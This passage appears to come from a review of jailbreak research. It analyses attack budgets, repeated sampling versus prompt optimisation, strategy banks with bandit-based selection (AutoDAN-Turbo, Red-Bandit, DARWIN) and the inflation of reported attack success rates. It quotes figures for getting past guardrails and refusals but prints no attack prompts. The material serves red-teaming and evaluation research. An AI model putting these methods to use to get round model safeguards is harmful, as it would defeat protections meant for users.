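Beyer and colleagues ran five attacks in the usual way on the first 100 HarmBench requests and saved every intermediate prompt. They then sampled many replies to each prompt at temperature 0.7, so they could work out afterwards how well any schedule would have done. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, BEAST (which builds a suffix by beam search) and REINFORCE-GCG (a version of GCG that learns from judged replies). Two of the four target models had extra protection. One was a Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing when it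 starts to produce harmful text. The other was a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, which can return to refusing after it has begun to comply.

The table gives success rates with 1 reply and with 50 for three of the attacks.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% → 73% | 18% → 44% | 61% → 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% → 65% | 12% → 36% | 71% → 96% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3% → 12% | 1% → 5% | 1% → 8% |
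| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 6% → 37% | 2% → 12% | 1% → 4% |

Against GCG, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one reply but more vulnerable with 50.

The evidence that sampling is a better use of the budget comes from comparisons at equal computation, where extra sampling raised success by up to 37 percentage points. The figures above are not enough to show this, because more replies can only raise a success rate. Extra sampling also matched the ordinary attacks with as little as a hundredth of the computation. Matching them with the least computation took 100 to 200 replies. For higher success targets, the most efficient number was close to 500, the maximum tested. The three schedules performed about equally well.

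A separate GCG experiment in the same paper shows how the two kinds of spending interact. The costs below follow from the paper's figures for Llama 3.1 8B, where a GCG step takes about 330 TFLOPs and a reply about 3.8. (The success rates after 250 steps differ somewhat from those in the first table, so the two tables shouldn't be mixed.)

| GCG steps | Replies | Cost in TFLOPs | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned |
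|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1,660 | 22% | 0% |
| 5 | 50 | 1,840 | 46% | 4% |
| 250 | 1 | 82,500 | 37% | 4% |
| 250 | 50 | 82,700 | 79% | 52% |

On Llama 3.1, five optimisation steps with 50 sampled replies beat 250 steps with one reply, using about 2% of the compute. On the deeply aligned model, neither long optimisation nor heavy sampling achieves much alone, but combining them succeeds on half the requests. Sampling can therefore replace optimisation on a weak target, but a harder target may need both.

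By this measure, optimisation is hardly necessary against Llama 3.1. Sampling 100 replies to each unmodified request already gave a 44% success rate and used little more of the budget than one GCG step.

The harm scores help explain why sampling works so well. Replies fell into rough clusters of refusals, vague or incomplete answers, and harmful answers. As GCG ran, refusals became rarer, but the remaining replies were mostly no more likely to be harmful than before. Several attacks barely improved their prompts, and only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced later prompts that worked better than the first.

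The best prompt can also depend on how many replies the attacker will draw. Beyer and colleagues replaced GCG's usual goal, a fixed compliant opening, with one that makes the first token of the reply as unpredictable as possible. After 250 steps on Llama 3.1, the new goal did worse than the usual one with one reply (29% compared with 37%) but slightly better with 50 (84% compared with 79%).

False positives inflate all of these rates. Two people checked 400 replies that the judge had flagged. They agreed with 59% of the flags on single replies, and with 54% where the judge had flagged just one of many replies. Beyer and colleagues' corrected rates for GCG on Llama 3.1 are 25% with one reply and 62% with 50. The first correction looks too small, since 59% of the uncorrected 32% is 19%. The second appears to treat the judge's errors as independent, so it is also too small if the judge repeats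 a mistake across replies to the same request. Sampling probably still has an advantage, because a request with several flagged replies is more likely to have a real success among them, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

### Scarce computation and scarce queries

Sampling a reply takes far less computation than a GCG step, because each step runs the target model on about 512 candidate suffixes. Beyer and colleagues estimate that a GCG step takes 92 times as much computation as a 256-token reply. A PAIR step takes 35 times as much as a reply, mainly because a 13-billion-parameter attacker model has to process its instructions and the history of attempts before it writes a new prompt. The raw FLOP figures in the paper's appendix give ratios of about 87 and 26. At those ratios, 50 extra replies add about 0.2% to the computation for a 250-step GCG run and about 10% to that for a 20-step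 PAIR run.

Counting queries matters much more for PAIR than for GCG. A GCG step uses hundreds of queries if every candidate counts, so one more reply is still negligible. But a PAIR step uses one query, the same as another reply to an old prompt. An attacker limited to 90 queries who uses 50 on extra replies has only 40 left for new prompts.

When queries are scarce, whether to spend the next one on a new prompt or on another reply to the current prompt depends on which is more likely to succeed. PAIR's later prompts aren't much better than its early ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PAIR finds most of its jailbreaks on the first or second query of a stream, which is why it runs 30 short streams. In Beyer and colleagues' tests, extra replies also helped PAIR less than they helped the other attacks, since PAIR already samples a reply at every step.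 Much of PAIR's apparent refinement may be repeated sampling with a new prompt each time.

Multi-turn attacks face a similar choice between continuing a conversation and starting again. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five such attacks with up to 50 interactions and then with at most 10 interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. On GPT-5, the success rate of XTeaming, which can restart with a different strategy, fell from 57% to 32%. Crescendo, which gradually steers a conversation using one fixed approach, stayed at 24 to 25%. High success with a large budget can therefore come more from the number of restarts than from the quality of each conversation.

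An attacker can also run the optimisation once and reuse the results. *SALSA* (2026) trains a generator on adversarial suffixes collected from three open models, then samples new ones to attack another model, Llama 2 13B Chat. Its success rate is 5% with one suffix, 48% with 15 and 96% with 100. The paper reports 0.041 seconds per request for 100 suffixes, which probably covers only the generator because the target could not write 100 replies in that time. The method saves a lot of computation, but the attacker may still need 100 queries to find a suffix that works.

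If the budget is in tokens, longer prompts also leave room for fewer attempts. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) places a request in a long context, which makes each attempt more effective. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best context length was 1,000 tokens, which allowed about nine attempts. With 50,000 tokens, the best length was 10,000, which allowed only about five.

### Prompt variants and repeated replies

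An attacker using Best-of-N, which samples without optimising, must still choose the number of prompt variants, $N$, and the number of replies to each, $M$. The usual choice is $M = 1$. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) compared sampling one reply to each of 500 randomly altered prompts with sampling 500 replies to the unaltered request. Against GPT-4o, the altered prompts succeeded on 56% of requests, 22 times the rate for the unaltered request. In a smaller test with spoken requests, success rose much more slowly when every attempt used the same alterations.

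These tests show that variation helps, but they compare extremes, so they don't establish whether two or three replies to each altered prompt would be worthwhile. The same paper gives some reason to think so. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted altered prompts that had worked once, the prompts worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some variants are evidently much better than others, but even the good ones often fail on a single reply.

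Biroli measured both dimensions together. If one reply to variant $a$ of request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_{i,a}$, the expected success rate over $n$ requests is

$$\text{ASR@}(N,M)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\left[\operatorname{E}_a\,(1-p_{i,a})^M\right]^N\right)$$

The inner average is the chance that all $M$ replies to a random variant fail. Raising it to the power $N$ gives the chance that all $N$ variants fail. With $M = 1$, this is the single-budget curve that Feng and colleagues modelled.

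The formula also shows why $M = 1$ is best when every query costs the same. For any spread of $p_{i,a}$ across variants,

$$\operatorname{E}_a\,(1-p_{i,a})^M \ \ge\ \left(1-\operatorname{E}_a\,p_{i,a}\right)^M$$

so $M$ replies to one variant fail together at least as often as single replies to $M$ different variants. If the variant is a bad one, all of its replies are likely to fail. The two sides are equal only if all variants are equally good.

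Biroli's model for the spread is

$$p_{i,a}=e^{-\alpha_i-\eta_{i,a}/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, $\alpha_i$ is a barrier that belongs to the request, and $\eta_{i,a}\ge 0$ is an extra barrier that depends on the variant. No variant can succeed more often than $e^{-\alpha_i}$. For a typical request, the fitted limit is about 7% on Gemma-2-9B, 16% on Qwen2.5-3B and 63% on Llama-3.1-8B. Extra replies to one variant are nearly as good as new variants until $M$ approaches the inverse of this limit, which is about 15 on Gemma but less than 2 on Llama. With five fitted numbers per model, the predicted success rates were off by an average of 3.6 percentage points for the smaller Qwen model, over all combinations of $N$ and $M$ up to 100. Fitting two numbers to each of the 400 requests only reduced this to 3.4.

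When computation is scarce, sampling more than one reply per prompt ($M > 1$) can be better, because the extra replies reuse the work of processing the prompt. Let $r$ be the computation needed to process a prompt relative to that needed to write a reply. Under Biroli's fit for Qwen2.5-3B, extra replies are worthwhile once $r$ exceeds about 0.05, and the best $M$ rises from 1.3 at $r = 0.1$ to 2.6 at $r = 0.4$ and about 4 at $r = 1$. Beyer and colleagues' compute figures imply that $r$ is about 0.6 for PAIR's prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and about 3 for AutoDAN's longer ones, so the saving isn't limited to unusual cases.

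With $r = 1$, the same fit implies that sampling four replies per variant instead of one reaches a given chance of success with 27% less computation but 17% more queries. An attacker running an open model would accept the extra queries to save computation, but one worried about an account ban would not.

### An example with 20 queries

Suppose an attacker has 20 queries and can send 20 variants once each or 5 variants four times each. Replies succeed 5% of the time on average in all three cases below, but the cases differ in how much the success rate varies between variants. Processing a prompt takes as much computation as writing a reply ($r = 1$), so the first plan uses 40 units of computation and the second uses 25. The last column shows the result of using the full 40 units with four replies per variant.

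| Chance of success per reply | 20 variants, 1 reply each | 5 variants, 4 replies each | 8 variants, 4 replies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every variant | 64% | 64% | 81% |
| 8% for half, 2% for the rest | 64% | 63% | 80% |
| 50% for one in ten, 0% for the rest | 64% | 39% | 55% |
| Queries | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Computation | 40 | 25 | 40 |

In the second case, four replies to one variant all fail with probability $(0.92^4+0.98^4)/2\approx0.82$, so five variants all fail with probability $0.82^5\approx0.37$. If variants are similar, repeating them needs almost no extra queries and saves a lot of computation. If most variants are useless, trying 20 different ones saves both queries and computation.

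An input guardrail makes the last case more likely. If its decisions never vary, $p$ is 0 for every variant it blocks. Repeated replies help only after a variant has passed, because each one is then another chance for the model's own refusals and any output classifier to fail. A fixed $M$ doesn't allow for this, but an adaptive schedule could.

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) is partly adaptive. It starts by sampling a few replies and draws more if none meets its criteria, which saves effort on easy requests. But it uses the replies to choose the optimiser's target, so its design doesn't show when an attacker should stop optimising and simply sample. Beyer and colleagues leave adaptive schedules to future work.

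The evidence for any particular division comes mostly from small open models without a separate guardrail. Beyer and colleagues mainly targeted models with at most 8 billion parameters, though sampling also helped BEAST and PAIR against Llama 3.1 70B. Biroli's targets had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the formula for $N$ and $M$ doesn't cover attacks that refine their prompts. The example also assumes that new variants are no better than old ones. If refinement makes later prompts more likely to work, 20 steps with one reply each have a further advantage over 5 steps with four replies each, because the longer search has more chances to improve its prompt.

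## Choosing from a bank of strategies

A strategy is a general approach that an attacker model can apply to any request. Order matters more for strategies than for random variants of a prompt, which are interchangeable, because one strategy may work on most requests while another never works. Methods with a strategy bank therefore try to use their first queries on the most promising strategies.

A bank method has four parts. The store holds the strategies, as written descriptions or as code. The admission rule determines which new strategies are added to it. The memory records past results, and the selection rule uses them to pick the next strategy to try on the current request.

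### The first banks

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a bank of strategies from scratch. The attack starts with ordinary attempts, which a scorer model rates, and then compares them in pairs. If the second attempt scored higher, another model describes what changed between the two prompts, and the attack adds that description to the bank. This rule is loose, because a score can rise for reasons unrelated to the strategy.

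The bank indexes each strategy by the target's reply just before the strategy raised the score. When the target refuses, the attack finds the stored replies most similar to the refusal and picks the strategies that raised the score most after those replies. The first query on each request uses no strategy because there is no reply to look up yet. If every refusal is the same, the attack retrieves the same few strategies each time.

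With a limit of 150 queries per request, AutoDAN-Turbo's successes took 6.7 queries on average, compared with 52.6 for PAIR and 51.7 for TAP. These averages leave out failures, and including them can shrink the advantage a lot. On Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 13.8 queries per success and PAIR averaged 88.6, but they succeeded on only 36.6% and 13.8% of requests. Counting each failure as 150 queries raises the averages to roughly 100 and 142.

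Before the test, AutoDAN-Turbo had also practised on the same HarmBench requests for five rounds. This probably explains little of its success, because Liu and colleagues found that its success rate fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fills its store of attacks from published research instead. A language model reads papers on jailbreaks, writes code for promising attacks and tests them on a few HarmBench requests. The store accepts only those that succeed at least 30% of the time. A memory records which attacks were used on past cases, each attack's success rate and cost, and what the method has already tried on the current request. A language model uses these records to choose the next attack.

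The table gives results on 240 HarmBench requests. The calls include those to the attacker's own models, so they aren't comparable with target queries.

| Method | Llama-3.1-70B: ASR | Calls per request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: ASR | Calls per request | Calls before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 26 | 4% | 25 | None |
| TAP | 60% | 762 | 5% | 723 | None |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 8 | 2% | 258 | 60,000 |
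| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 14 | 28% | 12 | 82 |

AutoDAN-Turbo needs very few queries on Llama but not on Claude, where its bank contained almost no strategies that worked, a problem no selection rule can fix. AutoRedTeamer did better on Claude with a bank of only 12 attacks, but on GPT-4o it scored 69% to AutoDAN-Turbo's 76%.

The 82 calls seem low for eight new attacks. About ten calls per attack leaves little room for validation, and a small validation set makes the admission rule unreliable. With ten test requests, for example, an attack with a true success rate of 15% would pass the 30% threshold 18% of the time. The count also excludes the work people put into the four attacks the store began with.

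### What a good ranking is worth

Suppose a bank has $K$ strategies and $m$ of them work on a particular request. If the attacker picks at random without repetition, the chance of finding at least one within $B$ tries is

$$1-\binom{K-m}{B}\Big/\binom{K}{B}$$

With 20 strategies, 2 of which work, the chances are:

| Tries | Random, no repetition | Random, with repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
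| 3 | 28% | 27% |
| 5 | 45% | 41% |
| 10 | 76% | 65% |

Choosing strategies at random without repetition takes 7 tries on average to find one that works. Following a ranking that always places a working strategy in its top three takes at most 3.

Ranking matters even more when a strategy works only some of the time. If each of the two good strategies succeeds on 30% of tries and the others never do, five random picks without repetition produce at least one success 15% of the time, compared with 83% for an attacker who knows a good strategy and repeats it five times.

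### The cost of finding out

An attacker who doesn't know which strategies are good has to use queries to find out. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") whose payouts a gambler doesn't know. Each query can exploit the strategy that looks best so far or explore one that might be better.

The usual measure of the cost is regret, the number of successes lost by not using the best option every time. Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, define it over $T$ queries as

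$$R(T)=T\mu^*-\operatorname{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_t\right]$$

where $\mu^*$ is the best option's average success rate and $X_t$ is 1 if query $t$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose one strategy works 50% of the time and nine others work 10% of the time. Giving all ten equal turns for 100 queries yields 14 successes on average instead of 50, so the regret is 36.

Three selection rules are common:

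- **Epsilon-greedy** uses the best option so far, except for a small fixed share of queries, when it picks at random.
- **Upper confidence bound (UCB)** adds a bonus to each option's observed success rate $\hat\mu_i$ and picks the highest total. The bonus is $c\sqrt{\ln n/n_i}$, where $n$ is the total number of tries, $n_i$ is the number for that option and $c$ controls how much the rule explores.
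- **Thompson sampling** keeps a Beta distribution for each option's success rate, draws one value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw.

None of these methods can learn much within one request. Trying 20 strategies five times each takes 100 queries, which is more than most tests allow. Even then, a strategy that works 30% of the time would fail all five tries 17% of the time. Bank methods therefore carry their results over from one request to the next, which helps only if the same strategies tend to work on different requests.

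Regret also doesn't quite match the attacker's goal, because it counts every success and an attacker needs only one per request. Once the strategy with the best average has failed on a request, the next choice should be the one most likely to work on requests where the first fails, even if its own average is mediocre.

### Experiments with bandits

Red-Bandit has ten attacker models, each trained to write prompts in one style. A bandit algorithm chooses among them based on whether Llama Guard rates the target's replies as unsafe. Ziakas and colleagues compared Red-Bandit with Atoxia, a single trained attacker model that doesn't adapt to the target.

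| Target | Atoxia: 1 → 10 attempts | Red-Bandit, UCB | Red-Bandit, epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.4% → 92.7% | 30.8% → 98.1% | 35.6% → 97.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.6% → 88.3% | 24.0% → 92.2% | 31.2% → 94.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.2% → 82.4% | 29.8% → 93.3% | 36.6% → 85.6% |

Red-Bandit succeeds less often than Atoxia when each gets one attempt, but more often when each gets ten. Ziakas and colleagues credit adaptive exploration, but repetition alone might produce the same pattern. If every attempt on GPT-4o had an independent 29.8% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed 97% of the time without any learning. Atoxia gains less from repetition, perhaps because its prompts resemble each other and fail on the same requests. The evaluation also counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and ten attempts give more chances for a harmless response to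 be counted that way.

A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B isolates the bandit's effect, with one attempt on each of 104 requests. With untrained attackers, replacing random selection with the bandit raised the success rate from 38.5% to 50.9%, or 13 more requests. With trained attackers, selection matters less because most of the options are good, and the rate rose only from 55.8% to 58.7%. That difference is three requests and could easily be chance.

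*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025), an entry in an Amazon competition on attacking coding assistants, had seven types of attack, each carried out over a conversation. It tried the types in turn over 200 conversations, then compared four rules for choosing among them over another 200.

| Target | Equal turns | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 85% | 84% | 84% |
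| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29% | 57% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80% | 85% | 87.5% | 87% |

Learning with Thompson sampling more than doubled the success rate on Claude but added only 6 percentage points on Llama, where nearly every attack type already worked. These figures exclude the first 200 of the 400 conversations. If 29% of those succeeded on Claude, Thompson sampling's success rate over all 400 was about 50%. The differences between the three learning rules are mostly too small to rank them, since each rate has a standard error of around 3 percentage points.

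Horal and colleagues also used bandits to choose among ten categories of harmful goal. UCB gave every category nearly equal turns, which they attribute to having too few conversations for so many categories. In the UCB formula, with $c = 2$ (their setting for attack types) and 200 tries in total, the bonus is 1.03 for an option with 20 tries and 0.92 for one with 25, so a category whose success rate is 11 points higher gets only about five extra tries. UCB needs a smaller $c$ or many more tries before it strongly favours any option.

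### When past results go out of date

An attacker can avoid some exploration by starting with results from earlier tests. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares rules for choosing from a fixed store of 30 attacks, with at most five attempts on each of 100 JailbreakBench requests. The simplest rule ranks the attacks by their success on 50 AdvBench requests. A second rule uses a language model to adjust that ranking to suit each request. A third, Thompson sampling, starts from the past success rates, giving them the weight of five tries per attack, and updates them after each request. The fourth combines the language model's ranking with feedback from earlier requests.

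The table shows success rates on GPT-5.2 with one and five attempts.

| Rule | No guardrail: 1 → 5 attempts | Llama Guard: 1 → 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Past success | 36% → 77% | 3% → 19% |
| Past success and language model | 39% → 79% | 5% → 28% |
| Thompson sampling | 43.2% → 77.6% | 5.4% → 25.4% |
| Language model and feedback | 44% → 79.8% | 14% → 34.6% |

Without a guardrail, the simple ranking is nearly as good as anything else. Llama Guard changes which attacks work. With it in place, the attack with the best record dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. An attacker following the old ranking wasted most of its five attempts. Both the language model and the feedback helped in this case.

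Trying strategies in a random order succeeded on 19% of requests within five attempts when GPT-5.2 had no guardrail. The gap between 19% and 77% probably overstates or understates the value of ranking, because the random baseline seems to use the same arbitrary order for every request. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this baseline succeeded on 15% of requests with one attempt and 72% with three. If each request had its own random order, three attempts would succeed at most three times as often as one on average, or on 45% of requests. The 19% may therefore come from an unlucky order.

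Thompson sampling is a better comparison. It reached 64% on GPT-5.2 without past results, so feedback during the test made up for much of the missing information. Collecting past results by running 30 attacks on 50 requests takes 1,500 attempts, three times the maximum in the test.

Across five orderings of the requests, Thompson sampling's success rate within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the target and defence. The success rate of the rule that combines a language model with feedback varied by at most 2 points. Under this rule's scoring formula, feedback can move an attack only a few places, and even 50 failures without a success lower it by only about four places out of 30. This keeps the rule stable, but it also means the rule can't quickly move up a good attack that the language model has ranked near the bottom.

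### Very large stores

A bandit that treats each option separately has to try them all, which is impossible for a bank with thousands of entries. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) combines about 50,000 harmful requests with 13,000 tactics. It trains a small neural network to predict success from numerical representations of the texts, so the result for one combination also informs the choice of similar ones. For each trial, the method scores 500 random combinations and tries the most promising one.

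Over 10,000 trials on Llama-3.3-70B, the most exploitative version of the bandit succeeded 55.8% of the time, compared with 18.3% for random combinations. But the bandit chooses the request as well as the tactic, so it can raise its success rate by favouring easy requests. It succeeded three times as often as random choice, but on only slightly more distinct requests (1,900 compared with 1,763). A version that explored more succeeded only 24.7% of the time, but on 2,240 distinct requests.

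Zymet and colleagues then tested a trained bandit on a fixed set of requests from HarmBench. After 10,000 training trials, it succeeded on 93.4% of the requests against Llama-3-70B, with up to 150 attempts at each. Without a comparison run that picks tactics at random for the same 150 attempts, it isn't clear how much the learned selection contributed.

The network's training transferred partly to a new target. A bandit trained on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25.4% of trials on Llama-3-70B, compared with 8.8% for random combinations and 45.0% for a bandit trained on Llama-3-70B itself.

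### DARWIN

DARWIN combines a growing bank of strategies with a learned method for choosing among them. Qi and colleagues started with 50 strategies and expanded the bank to 200 by collecting new ones from public sources, recombining and altering existing ones, and revising those that failed. To enter the bank, a new strategy must differ enough from the existing ones and succeed on at least 80% of test requests against a small open model run locally.

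For each request, the attack picks a strategy and, if it fails, applies a second and then a third on top of it. It can try up to 20 of these chains, for a maximum of 60 queries. Its memory is a table that scores how promising each strategy is as a follow-up to each of the others. All pairs start with the same score. A success raises a pair's chance of selection from 0.5% to nearly 10%, while a failure barely changes it, so the attack learns almost entirely from successes.

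The table gives results on HarmBench with a budget of 60 queries. MAJIC, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, uses a similar selection rule, but its bank of strategies doesn't grow. MAGIC trains an attacker model and has no explicit bank.

| Attack | GPT-5.5: ASR | Average queries | Claude Sonnet 4.6: ASR | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 35.5% | 55.7 | 1.5% | 60.0 |
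| AutoDAN-Turbo | 48.7% | 50.1 | 11.2% | 59.1 |
| MAJIC | 68.5% | 34.2 | 30.7% | 55.9 |
| MAGIC | 73.5% | 30.3 | 36.2% | 52.8 |
| DARWIN | 93.7% | 18.4 | 78.2% | 28.2 |

DARWIN did even better against guardrails on their own. It got past Qwen3Guard on 99.7% of requests with an average of 2.7 queries, and past YuFeng-XGuard on 99.2% with 3.7.

Removing one component at a time suggests that the store and the selection rule do different jobs:

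| Version of DARWIN | GPT-5.5: ASR | Average queries | Claude Sonnet 4.6: ASR | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.7% | 18.4 | 78.2% | 28.2 |
| No learned selection | 84.5% | 39.0 | 65.0% | 49.2 |
| No revision of failed strategies | 81.0% | 28.6 | 59.0% | 40.5 |
| No recombination | 79.5% | 30.7 | 56.5% | 43.1 |
| No new outside strategies | 76.8% | 32.9 | 52.0% | 45.8 |

Removing learned selection lowers the success rate the least of the four removals but raises the query count the most. The stored strategies mainly determine which requests the attack can succeed on, while selection mainly determines how many queries it needs.

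Qi and colleagues also tested picking at random from a store of 200 unevolved strategies, collected by searching outside sources. This succeeded on 25.2% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 78.2% for DARWIN, which differs in both its store and its selection rule. The evolved version without learned selection reached 65.0%, so learned selection accounts for perhaps 13 of the 53 points. Most of the other 40 probably come from better strategies, though the unevolved version may also lack DARWIN's ability to stack strategies and revise them during an attack.

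### How fair is the 60-query comparison?

The 60 queries don't include the work of building the bank, for which Qi and colleagues give no total. They kept the test requests out of the building process, unlike AutoDAN-Turbo's original test. Because candidates are tested on a local model, building the bank sends no queries to GPT-5.5 or Claude and carries no risk of detection. But it still takes computation and work that TAP doesn't need.

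DARWIN also uses what it learns from one request on later ones. Its memory starts fresh for each target and dataset, then lasts for the whole test. On GPT-5.5, it averages 18.4 queries per request, or about 7,400 across HarmBench's 400 requests. Qi and colleagues let the other attacks keep what they learned too, but TAP starts afresh on every request. The 18.4 average therefore describes an attacker with hundreds of requests for the same target. An attacker with a single request would have the bank of strategies but no memory of what works on that target, and would probably do worse. Reporting success on the first 20 requests separately would show how much worse.

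The budget may also stop TAP too early. Its average of 55.7 queries includes 60 for each failure, so its successes on GPT-5.5 took about 48 queries on average. Successes spread evenly over the budget would have averaged about 30. Either TAP was still improving when the budget ran out, and a larger budget would narrow the gap, or TAP's queries were counted in large batches.

The choice of judge matters less. When Qi and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro reassess the outputs that GPT-4o had judged, DARWIN's success rate on GPT-5.5 stayed at 93.7%. It is less clear how harmful the answers were. GPT-5.5's answers to DARWIN averaged 0.53 across all requests on a separate 0-to-1 scale for how specific and convincing they were. Even if the failures all scored 0, the successes averaged only about 0.57, so many of them were probably far from complete, convincing instructions.

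DARWIN's lead is large enough that none of this is likely to reverse the ranking. But the drop from 55.7 queries to 18.4 doesn't account for the effort of building the bank, so the total saving depends on how often someone uses it.

### Spreading the building cost

Let $F$ be the one-off cost of building a bank, $c_0$ the cost per request without it and $c_1$ the cost per request with it. The bank pays for itself after

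$$n^*=\frac{F}{c_0-c_1}$$

requests. The figures from Zhou and colleagues for Llama-3.1-70B allow a rough calculation. AutoDAN-Turbo took 60,000 calls to prepare and then saved 754 calls per request compared with TAP, so it breaks even after about 80 requests. Compared with PAIR, it saved only 18 calls per request and needs about 3,300. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it used more calls than PAIR even after the preparation, so it never breaks even.

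The figure of 60,000 may be too low. Liu and colleagues ran five rounds through 400 requests, with up to 150 attempts per request in each round, which allows as many as 300,000 attempts. If AutoDAN-Turbo used all of them, it would use fewer attempts overall than TAP only after about 400 requests.

We have to assume how many calls it took to build DARWIN's strategy bank. If Qi and colleagues tested 1,000 candidates on 50 requests each, that would have taken 50,000 calls. The next table combines this and two other assumed totals with the measured query counts for DARWIN and TAP on GPT-5.5. The last column accounts for DARWIN's higher success rate by comparing queries per success, about 20 for DARWIN and 157 for TAP.

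| Assumed building cost | Requests to break even | Successes to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 calls | 134 | 36 |
| 50,000 calls | 1,340 | 364 |
| 500,000 calls | 13,400 | 3,640 |

The table treats a call to the small local model as equal to a query to GPT-5.5. If a local call costs a tenth as much, the bank breaks even ten times sooner. Local calls don't matter to an attacker who only wants to avoid detection, so for them the bank is worthwhile from the first request. The cost can also be spread over other uses. For example, Qi and colleagues also used their attack to train a guardrail.

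A bank also has to save at least as many queries as it took to build before it goes out of date. RedTWIZ's success rate in the competition fell from 34.9% in the second tournament to 12.3% in the third, which Horal and colleagues attribute partly to stronger defences. If a bank like DARWIN's stayed useful for 500 requests, the saving of 37.3 queries per request would make up for at most about 18,700 calls used to build it.

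## Peak success and reliability

Most published attack success rates are peaks. Researchers try several configurations (settings such as the prompt template or the number of rounds) and put the best result in the headline, often after a single run. Reliability is how well that result holds up when something changes:

- the request, since an attack may work on nearly everything or only on an easy subset
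- the configuration, which for a fair test should include the target and any guardrail
- the random seed, because attacker models and targets choose their words partly at random
- the reply, since a prompt that worked once may fail when the attacker sends it again

An attack can succeed on most requests even if the prompts it finds don't work reliably. Best-of-N succeeded against GPT-4o on 89% of requests within 10,000 attempts, but Hughes and colleagues found that its successful prompts worked again only 24% of the time.

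### Why the best result is usually too high

A measured success rate is the true rate plus some luck. Choosing the highest of several measured rates favours lucky configurations, so the chosen one tends to score lower in a fresh run. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that this selection also makes the usual confidence intervals invalid for the winner.

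The table shows the highest success rate an evaluator should expect to measure across an attack's configurations if every configuration truly succeeds on 50% of requests and the errors are independent.

| Configurations tried | 100 requests each | 400 requests each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 54% | 52% |
| 9 | 57% | 54% |
| 36 | 61% | 55% |

Someone who tries 36 settings of their own attack and only one of an equally good rival should therefore expect their best result to be about 11 percentage points higher on 100 requests. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested this kind of comparison using two systems with the same true performance, one tuned over more configurations. The bias grew roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln H}$, where $H$ is the number of configurations, and shrank with the square root of the number of test items.

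Luck matters less if the configurations really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement, leaving aside any error that all candidates share, as

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured results, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution (0.85 for three draws, 1.49 for nine). If all the variation is real, $h^2 = 1$ and the overstatement is zero.

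The remedy is to choose the configuration on one set of data and report its result on another. An error bar around the winning score isn't enough. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) separates two questions: whether two systems chosen in advance differ by more than noise, and how much of a system's place in a ranking is due to noise.

The winner's curse also differs from crediting an attack with the best of many replies to one request, the practice that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. Extra replies help an attacker who needs one harmful answer, but nobody benefits when a configuration scores well by luck.

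### How typical is the best configuration?

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to report alongside the peak. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the gap between the best and the average configuration, as a share of the best:

$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

It is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds:

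$$\text{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v} S(v)\right|}{|P|}$$

where $S(v)$ is the set of requests on which configuration $v$ succeeds and $P$ is the full test set.

Maple and colleagues tested PAIR in nine configurations, combining its three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement in a single stream. In their second case study, they tested bijection learning in 36 configurations, combining six levels of substitution with six numbers of examples. This attack uses the examples to teach the target a letter-substitution code, then sends the request in that code. Both studies used the same 100 HarmBench requests.

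| Attack and target | Best | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
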